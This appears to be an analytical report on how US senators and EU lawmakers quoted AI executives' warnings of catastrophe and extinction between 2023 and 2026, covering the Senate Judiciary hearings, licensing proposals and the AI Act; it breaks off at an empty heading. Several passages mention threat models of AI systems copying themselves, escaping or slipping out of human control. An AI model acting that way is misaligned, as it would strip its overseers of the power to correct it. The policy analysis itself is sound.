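# How lawmakers have cited AI executives' warnings of catastrophe, 2023 to 2026

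## The statements lawmakers quote, and where in the legislative record they appear

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have quoted warnings from the heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies that AI could cause a catastrophe, in some cases human extinction. The quotations come from blog posts, open letters, interviews and testimony. Lawmakers have used them to argue for rules ranging from a duty to publish safety plans to a halt on building. In this report, a *risk statement* is a public warning of this kind by the head of an AI developer.

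Executives (the people who run AI developers), insiders (current or former employees) and outside scientists (researchers who work for no developer) all issue such warnings, and lawmakers often don't distinguish between them. The same statement can deserve more or less trust depending on who made it, because an executive has a product to sell and reasons to resist or win over regulators, while a university professor usually has neither.

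### The texts available by mid-2023

The oldest of the much-quoted texts is Sam Altman's February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. Altman wrote that the development of superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was ranking threats by severity. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to arrive but unlikely to kill every human being. He considered a malevolent machine less probable than a system that wipes people out while pursuing an unrelated goal because it does not care about them either way. He did not estimate how near such a system might be, writing, "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away."

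Altman wrote this post in 2015, before he was an AI executive. He headed Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. A few months later, he told a conference audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). By the time Senator Richard Blumenthal read the post's central sentence back to him at a hearing in May 2023, Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

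The second text came mostly from people outside the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, is an open letter from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, though Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives 29 March as the day Bengio, a leading AI scientist and Mila's founder, signed it. The Decoder also listed as signatories Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and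 three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

Two features of the pause letter recur in later legislative debates: it uses developers' own statements to argue against them, and it proposes a standard of proof. The letter quotes an OpenAI statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and replies, "That point is now." It says developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and should follow audited protocols that make those systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote claims ample legal precedent for this standard and cites the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. But those principles set a much weaker standard, asking only that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". A car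 can meet the OECD standard because most people consider some risk from driving reasonable, but nobody could show beyond a reasonable doubt that a car will never hurt anyone.

The heads of the leading developers put their own names to a warning two months later. On 30 May 2023 a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco published the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which consists of one sentence. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", it begins, and the rest names the company this priority should keep: "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." Five company heads appear among the signatories of this extinction statement:

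- Sam Altman, OpenAI
- Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic
- Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI
- Emad Mostaque, Stability AI

Other signatories included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists from outside the AI companies; and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US House of Representatives. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories on the first day. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had verified signatures by email or personal contact and that leaders from Meta had not signed.

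The sentence is so short that people easily read more into it than the signatories agreed to. They agreed that the dangers from AI and nuclear war both belong among the world's priorities, not that the two are equally large. The sentence contains no probability, date or proposal for a law. Yet the Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune wrote of threats "on par with" nuclear warfare and pandemics. The Center also sorts the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and puts Hassabis and Amodei in the first group and Altman in the second. A politician who says that AI scientists fear extinction may therefore be relying partly on chief executives. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September 2023.

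### Where a quotation can appear

A lawmaker can bring an AI executive's warning into the official record at several points, from the start of a hearing to the text of a law. Where it appears matters legally, because courts treat a senator's remark very differently from a sentence in a statute.

| Place | Who produces it, and when | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opening remarks | A committee member, at the start of a hearing | No direct effect; courts give one member's words little weight |
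| Question to a witness | A member asks and the witness answers during the hearing | Creates no duty; the answer is testimony and can serve as evidence for a later law |
| Written question for the record | A member sends it after the hearing and the witness replies in writing | Much the same as spoken testimony |
| Committee analysis | Committee staff, before members vote on a bill; routine in California | Background that may help a court with unclear wording |
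| Sponsor's memorandum | The legislator who introduces a bill, to explain it; routine in New York | Background as well, from one legislator's side |
| Findings | The legislature, in the opening section of a US bill | Part of the statute after enactment, but creates no duties; guides interpretation and can help defend the law |
| Recital | The EU's legislators, in numbered paragraphs before the articles of a law | Not binding; guides interpretation |

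A press release lies outside the record altogether. It has no legal weight, though it may reach more voters than any hearing.

Nothing in the table is an operative provision, the part of a law that creates duties, powers and penalties. Killion (2022) explains in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that findings generally have no independent legal effect and cannot override the plain meaning of a specific provision. Findings in a bill's text still count for more than findings in a committee report. If Congress enacts the bill, they become part of the statute, and a court may regard them as more authoritative because both houses voted for them.

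Findings can also have effects that their drafters did not want. Killion gives the example of the Americans with Disabilities Act, in which Congress included a finding on how many Americans had disabilities. In 2002 the Supreme Court reasoned that the number would have been much higher if Congress had meant to cover everyone with a minor impairment, so it read "disability" narrowly. Congress had to amend the law in 2008 to undo this. If an AI bill's findings mention only human extinction, a developer could similarly argue that Congress had only the most extreme harms in mind.

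Testimony can sometimes support a law that contains no findings. The statute that banned racial discrimination by hotels had none, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1964, relying on what it called "voluminous testimony" that such discrimination impeded travel between states. An executive's testimony to a committee could in principle support a law in the same way, even if no one copies it into the bill.

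Recitals in EU law resemble findings but follow stricter style conventions. According to EUPATI's *Recital (EU)*, a glossary entry from a European patient-education programme, recitals set out the reasons for a law's operative provisions while avoiding normative language and political argument. A quotation from a chief executive would seem out of place there. The reasons can still matter a good deal, because the EU's Court of Justice has relied on recitals to work out a law's purpose, for instance in *Ziolkowski* (2011), a case on the residence rights of EU citizens.

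### A statute that findings did not save

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Morrison* (2000) shows that congressional findings can achieve little when a court doubts the legal theory behind them. Christy Brzonkala, a student, sued two fellow students whom she accused of rape. She relied on a section of the Violence Against Women Act of 1994 that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court. Congress may legislate only under powers that the Constitution grants, and it had based this section chiefly on its power to regulate commerce among the states. It had collected evidence to support this, and found that such violence deterred people from travelling and working across state lines, lowered national productivity and raised medical costs.

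Five years earlier, in *United States v. Lopez*, the Court had struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. One weakness of that law was that Congress had made no findings about commerce. The 1994 act had "numerous findings", but the Court still ruled against it, by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "the existence of congressional findings is not sufficient, by itself", to sustain such a law. He reasoned that violence is not economic activity, and that if Congress could regulate it because of its remote effects on the economy, Congress could regulate any crime. Judges, in his view, ultimately decide whether an activity affects commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. Justice David Souter argued in dissent that the Constitution gives Congress the job of weighing conflicting evidence.

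The findings in *Morrison* appeared in committee and conference reports, not in the statute's opening section, but the majority's reasoning did not depend on that. Selling access to an AI model is plainly commerce, so a federal law on AI developers would seldom face the objection raised in *Morrison*, and state legislatures do not need the federal commerce power to act. The case's narrower point still applies to AI laws, because a legislature cannot settle a constitutional question by declaring the facts to be in its favour.

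Free-speech cases may be a more serious test for AI laws. Killion notes that when the government restricts protected speech to prevent a harm, the Supreme Court has required it to show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural". A company that objects to publishing safety reports might bring a free-speech challenge, and the outcome would depend partly on how strictly the court reviewed the law. Under strict review, a chief executive's forecast about systems nobody has built yet would be weak evidence, and records of actual incidents would help the state more.

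### The argument a citation usually serves

Lawmakers seldom spell out why an executive's warning should count. The reasoning usually runs as follows:

1. The builder of a product says that it may cause a catastrophe.
2. The builder is well informed and seems to be speaking against its own commercial interest.
3. So the legislature may treat the risk as real.
4. So the developer should have to show that a system is safe before going ahead.

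The first step involves an unstated shift from future AI systems to current products. In 2015 Altman wrote about superhuman machines that he thought were probably still somewhat far off, and the Center for AI Safety attributed the danger to "advanced, future AI systems". Neither text is about the chatbots on sale at the time of a hearing. The step holds if the law covers future systems or if today's products are a stage on the way to them, but a lawmaker has to argue separately that one of these is true.

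The second step relies on the intuition that people rarely say things that damage their own interests unless they believe them, which courts also use when they admit certain hearsay. But the warnings may not damage the companies. On the day the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether it was a marketing ploy, since warning that a product could end the world may also make it sound powerful and worth buying. Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the firms it covers, for example through licensing costs that a large company can afford and a small rival cannot. Both suspicions apply less to the 2015 post because Altman had no AI model to sell, but for the same reason the post is weaker evidence of inside knowledge. Knowing how to build a system also does not tell anyone how likely it is to end human life,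 so a chief executive may be guessing about that like everyone else.

The outside scientists Hinton and Bengio also signed the extinction statement, and a legislature that relies on them does not have to decide what Altman stood to gain. For the third step, treating the risk as real, a legislature only has to find the risk plausible enough to act on, and legislatures often act on disputed forecasts.

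The fourth step, which concerns whether the developer must show that a system is safe or the state must show that it is dangerous, does not follow from the first three. Someone can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still think the state should have to make its case first, so the step needs a further premise about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty. American law treats different goods differently. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while the makers of most consumer products may sell first and answer for harm afterwards. Those who would treat AI like medicine argue that extinction is irreversible and that the developer has both the information and the profits. Their opponents reply that no one can prove the absence of every danger, and that delay also harms people if it holds back useful technology. An executive's warning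 does not settle this disagreement. The pause letter explicitly stated the missing premise when it asked for confidence in safety before development, but the extinction statement did not include it.

Milder duties don't depend on that premise. A legislature that takes the risk seriously has enough reason to make developers disclose their safety tests, report accidents or protect employees who raise concerns, because these rules mainly help the state find out how large the danger is. Altman took roughly this approach in a second blog post in 2015. He asked governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence through a new agency, to which companies would periodically show what their systems could do, and he wanted safeguards during development that slowed innovation as little as possible. He also made a much stronger proposal, that the first such system be required to operate under a rule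 that it cannot harm humanity, though he added that nobody knew how to implement this.

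## The US Senate Judiciary hearings of 2023 and the first replies

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held hearings on regulating AI on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Both men wanted to regulate AI, but they worried about different things. Many of the senators who spoke in May regretted that Congress had left social media companies alone in their early years, and they did not want to do the same with AI.

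### 16 May: a sentence about extinction becomes a question about jobs

Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then listed harms such as fraud, disinformation and housing discrimination, and said his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Three witnesses testified under oath: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies but ran none of the leading developers.

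*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript for the website Tech Policy Press, records the exchange that later made the hearing famous. Blumenthal told Altman "I think you have said", and accurately read out the 2015 blog post's sentence on the greatest threat to humanity. He did not mention the source or that the words were eight years old, and he immediately offered an interpretation: "You may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs." He then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about employment.

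Altman's post was about human extinction, not unemployment, but he did not correct the senator. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it was good at tasks but not at whole jobs, and that it would entirely automate some jobs while creating better ones. He never said what his biggest nightmare was. Montgomery, who spoke next, also talked about jobs.

Marcus first said he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human abilities) would eventually replace a large share of human work, perhaps in 50 years. He then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and pointed out that Altman had never said what that fear was. "I think it's germane to find out," Marcus said.

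When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman said his worst fears were that "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways but described none, and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." Blumenthal thanked him and asked nothing further.

Altman's sworn answer is much weaker evidence that AI might end humanity than the blog post is, because "significant harm to the world" could describe a financial crisis. Anyone who cites the hearing for a warning of extinction is citing words that Blumenthal read aloud and that Altman neither repeated nor withdrew. Altman had probably not changed his mind since 2015, because he signed the extinction statement two weeks after the hearing. He may have been cautious under oath, or he may have answered the question about jobs because it was the easier half of what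 Blumenthal asked.

Senators used the milder words more often. Dick Durbin, the chair of the full committee, soon repeated Altman's "quite wrong" together with Marcus's warning that democracy was under threat, and asked which part of the government could respond to a challenge of that size. He also said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman's manner strengthened the impression that he was speaking against his own interest. Marcus, who was sitting beside him, told the committee that Altman's sincerity was more obvious in person than on television, and Blumenthal called the witnesses' willingness to take part "genuine and authentic". When John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and held no equity in OpenAI.

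Kennedy was the only senator to speak at any length about AI killing everyone, and he quoted nobody. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill all of us, and that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it badly anyway. Near the end, Hawley read out a list he had been keeping of the dangers of AI and asked, "Did I miss anything?" The list covered lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections, but not the threat to humanity's existence, which Blumenthal had read out at the same hearing.

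### The licence Altman proposed

Altman had come with a remedy. In his opening statement he suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power: nobody can simply decide to build a reactor, because a commission has to license it first. Graham wanted an agency that could grant a licence and take it away, and Altman agreed. When Kennedy demanded specifics, Altman set out a plan in three parts:

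- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could withdraw the licence.
- A set of safety standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before release, for example a test of whether it can copy itself and escape.
- Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where regulators would draw the line. Altman said the easiest rule to write would set a threshold for the computing power used to build a model, which regulators could move as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he said would be more accurate but harder to define. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named a model that can persuade or manipulate people and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

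His first example to Ossoff is hard to reconcile with what he had told Senator Mazie Hirono earlier. She doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, and he replied that he did not want one for what current models could do. He wanted it for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. Yet he had also told Hawley that current models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. GPT-4 might therefore already have needed a licence under the example he gave Ossoff, although it would not have needed one under his answer to Hirono.

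The written version was softer, with Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asking the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above the threshold. The "or" matters because registration would only inform the government that a model exists, without the power to refuse it that licensing gives. OpenAI's website dates the submission 22 June 2023, but Altman plainly wrote the text for the May hearing, since he refers to a meeting with the President "earlier this month" and his references carry access dates in mid-May. The June date may belong to his replies to senators' written questions, which the site links from the same page.

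The written testimony contains no warning of extinction. Altman came closest when he promised to test for capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". Most of the text describes OpenAI's products, safety practices and customers, including a pool installer with dyslexia who used AI to write his emails. Altman argued for licensing on the general ground that the most powerful models should meet safety requirements, and did not rely on the 2015 sentence.

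Marcus made a stronger case for putting the burden of proof on developers. He wanted a review before wide release like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines, in which a company must "make a safety case and say why the benefits outweigh the harms" and qualified outsiders judge it. He thought a product for a hundred million people needed someone to look at it first, while a release to a million might not. He based his argument on faults that chatbots already had, so it did not depend on whether AI could kill everyone. One chatbot, for example, had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist.

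Montgomery was the one witness who disagreed, saying IBM wanted "precision regulation", with strict rules for risky uses and no general regulator for the technology. Hirono objected that it is hard to sort systems by use in advance, because the same system can write a joke or assist with election fraud.

The pause letter, the most demanding proposal of that spring, also came up, but no one at the hearing really argued for it. Hawley described it as a call for a moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, reminded him that it covered only systems beyond GPT-4. Marcus said that he had signed to draw attention to the problems, and that the moratorium he cared about was on mass deployment without a safety case. Altman rejected a pause for a fixed period and said that audits and safety standards mattered more. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans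 to do so within six months. (Hendrix's transcript runs this answer into Hawley's question as if the senator were speaking.) Blumenthal warned that adversaries would keep moving ahead, and Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing."

### 25 July: Amodei's narrower warning

By the second hearing, the heads of several developers had signed the extinction statement, and seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal now spoke openly of extinction. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he told the witnesses that they had given "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers, "potentially even human extinction", and that many other experts with first-hand knowledge had said the same. He called the panel "three true experts", giving the same standing to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which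 sold an AI model called Claude, as to Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who were university professors.

Amodei divided the risks by time. In the short term, he saw bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. In the medium term, he said, people could misuse systems that had become good at science and engineering. In the long term, truly autonomous models might threaten humanity. He spoke mainly about the medium-term risks, which he said combined "imminence and severity", and particularly about biological weapons.

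Amodei argued that some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that this scarcity helps protect the public. In a six-month study, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had found that existing AI tools could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the tools he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. Asked at the end for his main recommendation, he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, with some chance of 2024.

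Amodei's warning differs in kind from a claim about extinction. His scenario involves a human attacker who wants to kill but lacks the skill, so accepting it doesn't require believing that a machine could develop aims of its own. A large biological attack could also kill a great many people and still leave most of humanity alive. Amodei described a mechanism and gave a date, and other experts could repeat the study, whereas the extinction statement gives legislators nothing comparable to check. Still, the senators had to take Anthropic's word for its findings. Amodei said that government officials had found the results "disquieting", but he did not describe the experiments in his oral statement. His forecast also depended on progress continuing at the same pace.

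Amodei asked that new models be required to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, including tests by third parties and by national security experts in government. This would burden developers less than having to prove that a model is safe, because they would only have to pass the tests that exist. Amodei acknowledged that those tests were poor. He said companies would probably run them, conclude that a system was safe and turn out to be wrong, perhaps repeatedly, so regulators would also need the power to order recalls. Without better measurement, he said, the whole regulatory process would be "a rubber stamp". He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the work.

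Bengio repeated Altman's warning from May, but changed its wording. "As Sam Altman said here," he told the senators, "if this technology goes wrong, it could go terribly wrong." Altman had said "quite wrong". The change is small, but it shows how an executive's warning can become stronger in repetition, even when a careful scientist repeats it. Bengio's own concern was that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He wanted licences for developers, independent audits, and publicly funded laboratories, overseen by several countries, to work on defences against rogue systems. He said good regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100", but did not explain the calculation.

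Russell had spent most of the previous decade studying how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He reminded the committee that the mathematician Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines could be expected to take control. He said it was as if aliens had emailed humanity to announce their arrival and received an out-of-office reply. He proposed a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself, and compulsory withdrawal of systems that break the rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons. A company that had to keep its product off the market until it could show that the fault would never recur would have a strong reason to find out how the product works.

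Russell went further than either executive on the burden of proof. He said it would be "no excuse" for developers to claim that such behaviour was too hard to prevent in a language model. He cited nuclear power, where designers had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, a figure he believed had since risen to ten million. He suggested reversing the usual rule for computers, so that a machine would run only programs it could first prove to be safe.

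Blumenthal summarized the testimony loosely. He said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away, and was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei replied that two to three years was his estimate for the biological risks, and that truly autonomous models would take longer, though possibly not much longer. Bengio said superhuman AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away, because nobody can predict research. Blumenthal had applied Amodei's estimate for biological risks to superhuman AI, and someone who read only his remarks would not know that two witnesses had corrected him.

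Blumenthal quoted mostly from Russell. He read out a remark in Russell's written testimony by the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". He also referred to the joke about the email, calling it a siren. He quoted Amodei's phrase about working with "world-class biosecurity experts" to ask whether the law should set qualifications for testers, since another company had reportedly used graduate students.

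Hawley cited press reports that Google had put $300 million into Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 per cent, and a *Wall Street Journal* article on contractors in Kenya who had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. He thought the true nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He also took up one of Amodei's recommendations, securing the supply of chips, to argue for cutting economic ties with China. When he asked about banning Chinese components, Amodei said that he knew little about it and was more worried about American technology ending up in the wrong places.

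### The framework and the hearing of 12 September

A few days before the third hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page outline for a law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Its first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The senators quoted no executive in the outline and did not mention extinction.

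Most of its contents had come up at the earlier hearings, with a variety of reasons behind them.

| Part of the framework | Who had raised it | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | Altman and Graham in May, Bengio in July | The power of future systems; the comparison with nuclear plants; loss of control |
| A right to sue, and no immunity under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post | Graham and Hawley in May | Families could not sue social media companies |
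| Export limits on chips and models | Amodei in July, on securing the supply chain | Keeping the technology from adversaries |
| Reports of dangerous incidents | Blumenthal in July, with all three witnesses agreeing | Aviation already has such a system |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff | Hawley in May and Blumenthal in July, on captured agencies | Industries tend to control the agencies that oversee them |

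The executives' warnings were one support for the licensing proposal, and probably not the main one. No executive had told the subcommittee that facial recognition could cause a catastrophe, yet the proposal covered it. Without those warnings, the senators would still have had Marcus's argument about unreliable products, Bengio's request for licences and Graham's comparison with nuclear reactors. When Blumenthal first listed licensing among his proposed rules in July, he presented it as part of a consensus that the hearings had built, along with limits on the use of AI in elections and labels for AI-generated content.

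The senators' licensing framework would have been harder to propose without Altman's endorsement of licensing. A senator who proposes a licence can usually expect the industry to call it unworkable, but here the industry's best-known company had asked for one. Altman had told Hirono that licensing was not for the models of the day, yet the senators named his current product as an example of what it should cover. They did not ask for proof of safety, so a company could have maintained all the required programmes, earned its licence and still released a model that nobody had shown to be safe. Congress never enacted the framework.

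The witnesses on 12 September were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University; and William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train large AI models (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). Smith supported licensing for advanced models. Hartzog thought transparency rules and audits were half-measures unless lawmakers also limited what companies may build and do.

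Dally challenged the warnings, telling the senators that an uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was science fiction. He argued that an AI model is a computer program limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it can produce, and that people will always decide how much authority to give it. If he was right, a legislature should regulate particular uses, such as a model that steers a car or screens patients, and could ignore the prospect of a program escaping human control.

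Dally's argument is strongest against anyone who treated the chatbots of 2023 as nearly out of control. Amodei had said in July that programs such as AutoGPT, which let chatbots act on the internet by themselves, were not yet particularly effective. But he had also called them "a taste of the future", and such programs weaken Dally's assurance that people decide how much authority to give away. Outsiders had built AutoGPT within weeks of OpenAI releasing the tools that inspired it, as Marcus told the committee in May, and no one had approved it. Dally also argued that training limits a language model. It does, but as Russell testified, developers do not know what objectives the model has absorbed from imitating people, so they cannot say exactly where the limits are. Nvidia also had a financial interest, because requiring a licence to train large models could reduce demand for its chips.

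### Warnings that help incumbents

Marcus, sitting next to Altman, warned of regulatory capture at the first hearing. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Marcus answered that it could appear to act while achieving nothing except to "keep out the little players". Altman had just described much the same danger, saying that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that small companies and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use, needed room to work.

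Hawley said that American agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to watch, and he preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus thought that lawsuits, which can take a decade, would be too slow for many of the harms. By July, Blumenthal still wanted an agency but had accepted much of Hawley's argument, and he described private lawsuits as a check on captured regulators. In May he had also said that the companies' scientists would "run circles" around an agency without scientific expertise. A regulator that depends on the firms it regulates to explain their products can be captured without anybody intending it.

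The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen developed the argument in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old observation that Baptists supported alcohol prohibition out of conviction and bootleggers supported it because it made them rich. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists sincerely fear disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel closed to start-ups and open-source projects. This version does not depend on Altman lying, since the bootleggers may write the law even if every Baptist is honest.

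In October the AI scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were creating fear of human extinction to bring about burdensome rules. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for regulation that would leave a few companies in control of the technology.

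The hearings contain some evidence for this view. When Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to dominate AI, Altman said there were benefits as well as dangers, since a small number of leading developers is easier to watch. In July Amodei argued that large open-source models were on "a very dangerous path", because a company that releases a model this way can no longer monitor its use or cut off users who abuse it. His argument has merit, but restricting such releases would also restrict Meta, which was giving away models that competed with Anthropic's.

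But a motive for saying something does not make it false. Bengio agreed with Amodei about open models, although he had supported open-source software throughout his career and had no AI model to sell. He and Russell both wanted licences and feared losing control of advanced AI. The large companies also disagreed among themselves. IBM, which could have afforded any licence, told Graham that a new agency was unnecessary. The critics had interests too, so disqualifying every witness with a financial stake would leave very few people on either side. Andreessen invested in start-ups, and LeCun worked for the company that rules on open models would have hit hardest.

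The regulatory capture argument is a stronger objection to licensing than to the warning itself. Someone who accepts the extinction statement can still object to a licence that only five companies could obtain, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary may still want a right to sue for ordinary harms. Blumenthal and Hawley seem to have understood this, since their framework includes both conflict-of-interest rules and private lawsuits. A threshold that exempts small developers would answer part of Andreessen's objection, as Altman suggested, but only if it stayed high as computing became cheaper. The capture argument lasted longer than the framework. J.D. Vance later made his own version of it, and by May 2025 Altman himself was speaking against requiring government approval before release.

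### Extinction and present harms

Other critics had no objection to regulation but feared that lawmakers would regulate the wrong thing. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply. They argued that talk of hypothetical future minds diverted attention from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and filling the world with synthetic text and images. An editorial in the journal *Nature* made a similar case in June. Legislatures have limited time, and listening to executives talk about superintelligence leaves less of it for examining their companies' current conduct.

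At the May hearing, talk of extinction did not obviously displace present harms. Towards the end, Altman said that they had spent most of the day on current risks, which he thought was appropriate. The senators had asked about copyright, local newspapers, election fraud, children and languages other than English. Even Blumenthal's quotation about the end of humanity led to a discussion of employment instead. Extinction was more prominent in July, but Blumenthal's first question was still about the 2024 election, and Hawley brought up the Kenyan contractors. Between the hearings, the two senators introduced their first joint bill, which would have helped people with ordinary complaints by denying AI companies the protection of Section 230.

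The critics' case is stronger when it rests on what the executives proposed. Altman's proposed licence would have applied to future systems but not to GPT-4. He was less definite about present harms. When Graham asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue under existing law, Altman said this was beyond his expertise. When Graham pressed him, he said companies should have clear responsibility. Montgomery, whose company opposed the new agency, told Welch that one danger of waiting for a regulator was "not holding companies accountable for the harms that they're causing today".

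Whether the two concerns compete depends on the rule. An agency with a fixed budget has to choose between hiring experts on biological weapons and experts on discrimination in lending. But incident reports, outside access to models and a right to sue help against both kinds of harm, and Amodei argued in July that a testing regime could start with one concern and later cover many others. Russell, who worked on loss of control, also asked the committee for an absolute right to know whether one is talking to a machine.

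## The extinction statement in the debates on the EU AI Act

European lawmakers already had a draft law when the warnings of 2023 arrived. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, had published its plan for an AI Act in April 2021. The plan would regulate AI by use, banning a few uses (such as social scoring, in which governments rate citizens' behaviour), putting strict duties on "high-risk" uses (such as sorting job applicants), and leaving most others alone. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, then had to agree on a text.

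A warning about extinction fits poorly into a law that classifies AI systems by their use. The signatories feared what very capable systems might do, whatever their intended purpose, and a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 has no single use to classify. The main question in Brussels was therefore whether the law should cover the models themselves or only their applications.

### Twelve MEPs answer the pause letter

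On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the Act replied to the pause letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI*. They came from five party groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR. They included the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, the two rapporteurs who were steering the Act through Parliament.

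The twelve MEPs shared some of the pause letter's concerns but rejected "some of its more alarmist statements". They said they agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". That reading suited them, because the letter's main demand was a halt, which they did not support. Tudorache was blunter, calling the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", though also "another signal" that politicians should pay attention, according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*.

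The MEPs acknowledged that the Act dealt with specific high-risk uses, and said they were determined to add rules for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their applications. They also asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI. Britain held one that November. The MEPs called on AI laboratories to "maintain control over the evolution" of what they were building, but this request had no legal force. They did not take up the pause letter's demand for proof of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt".

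### The plenary debate of June 2023

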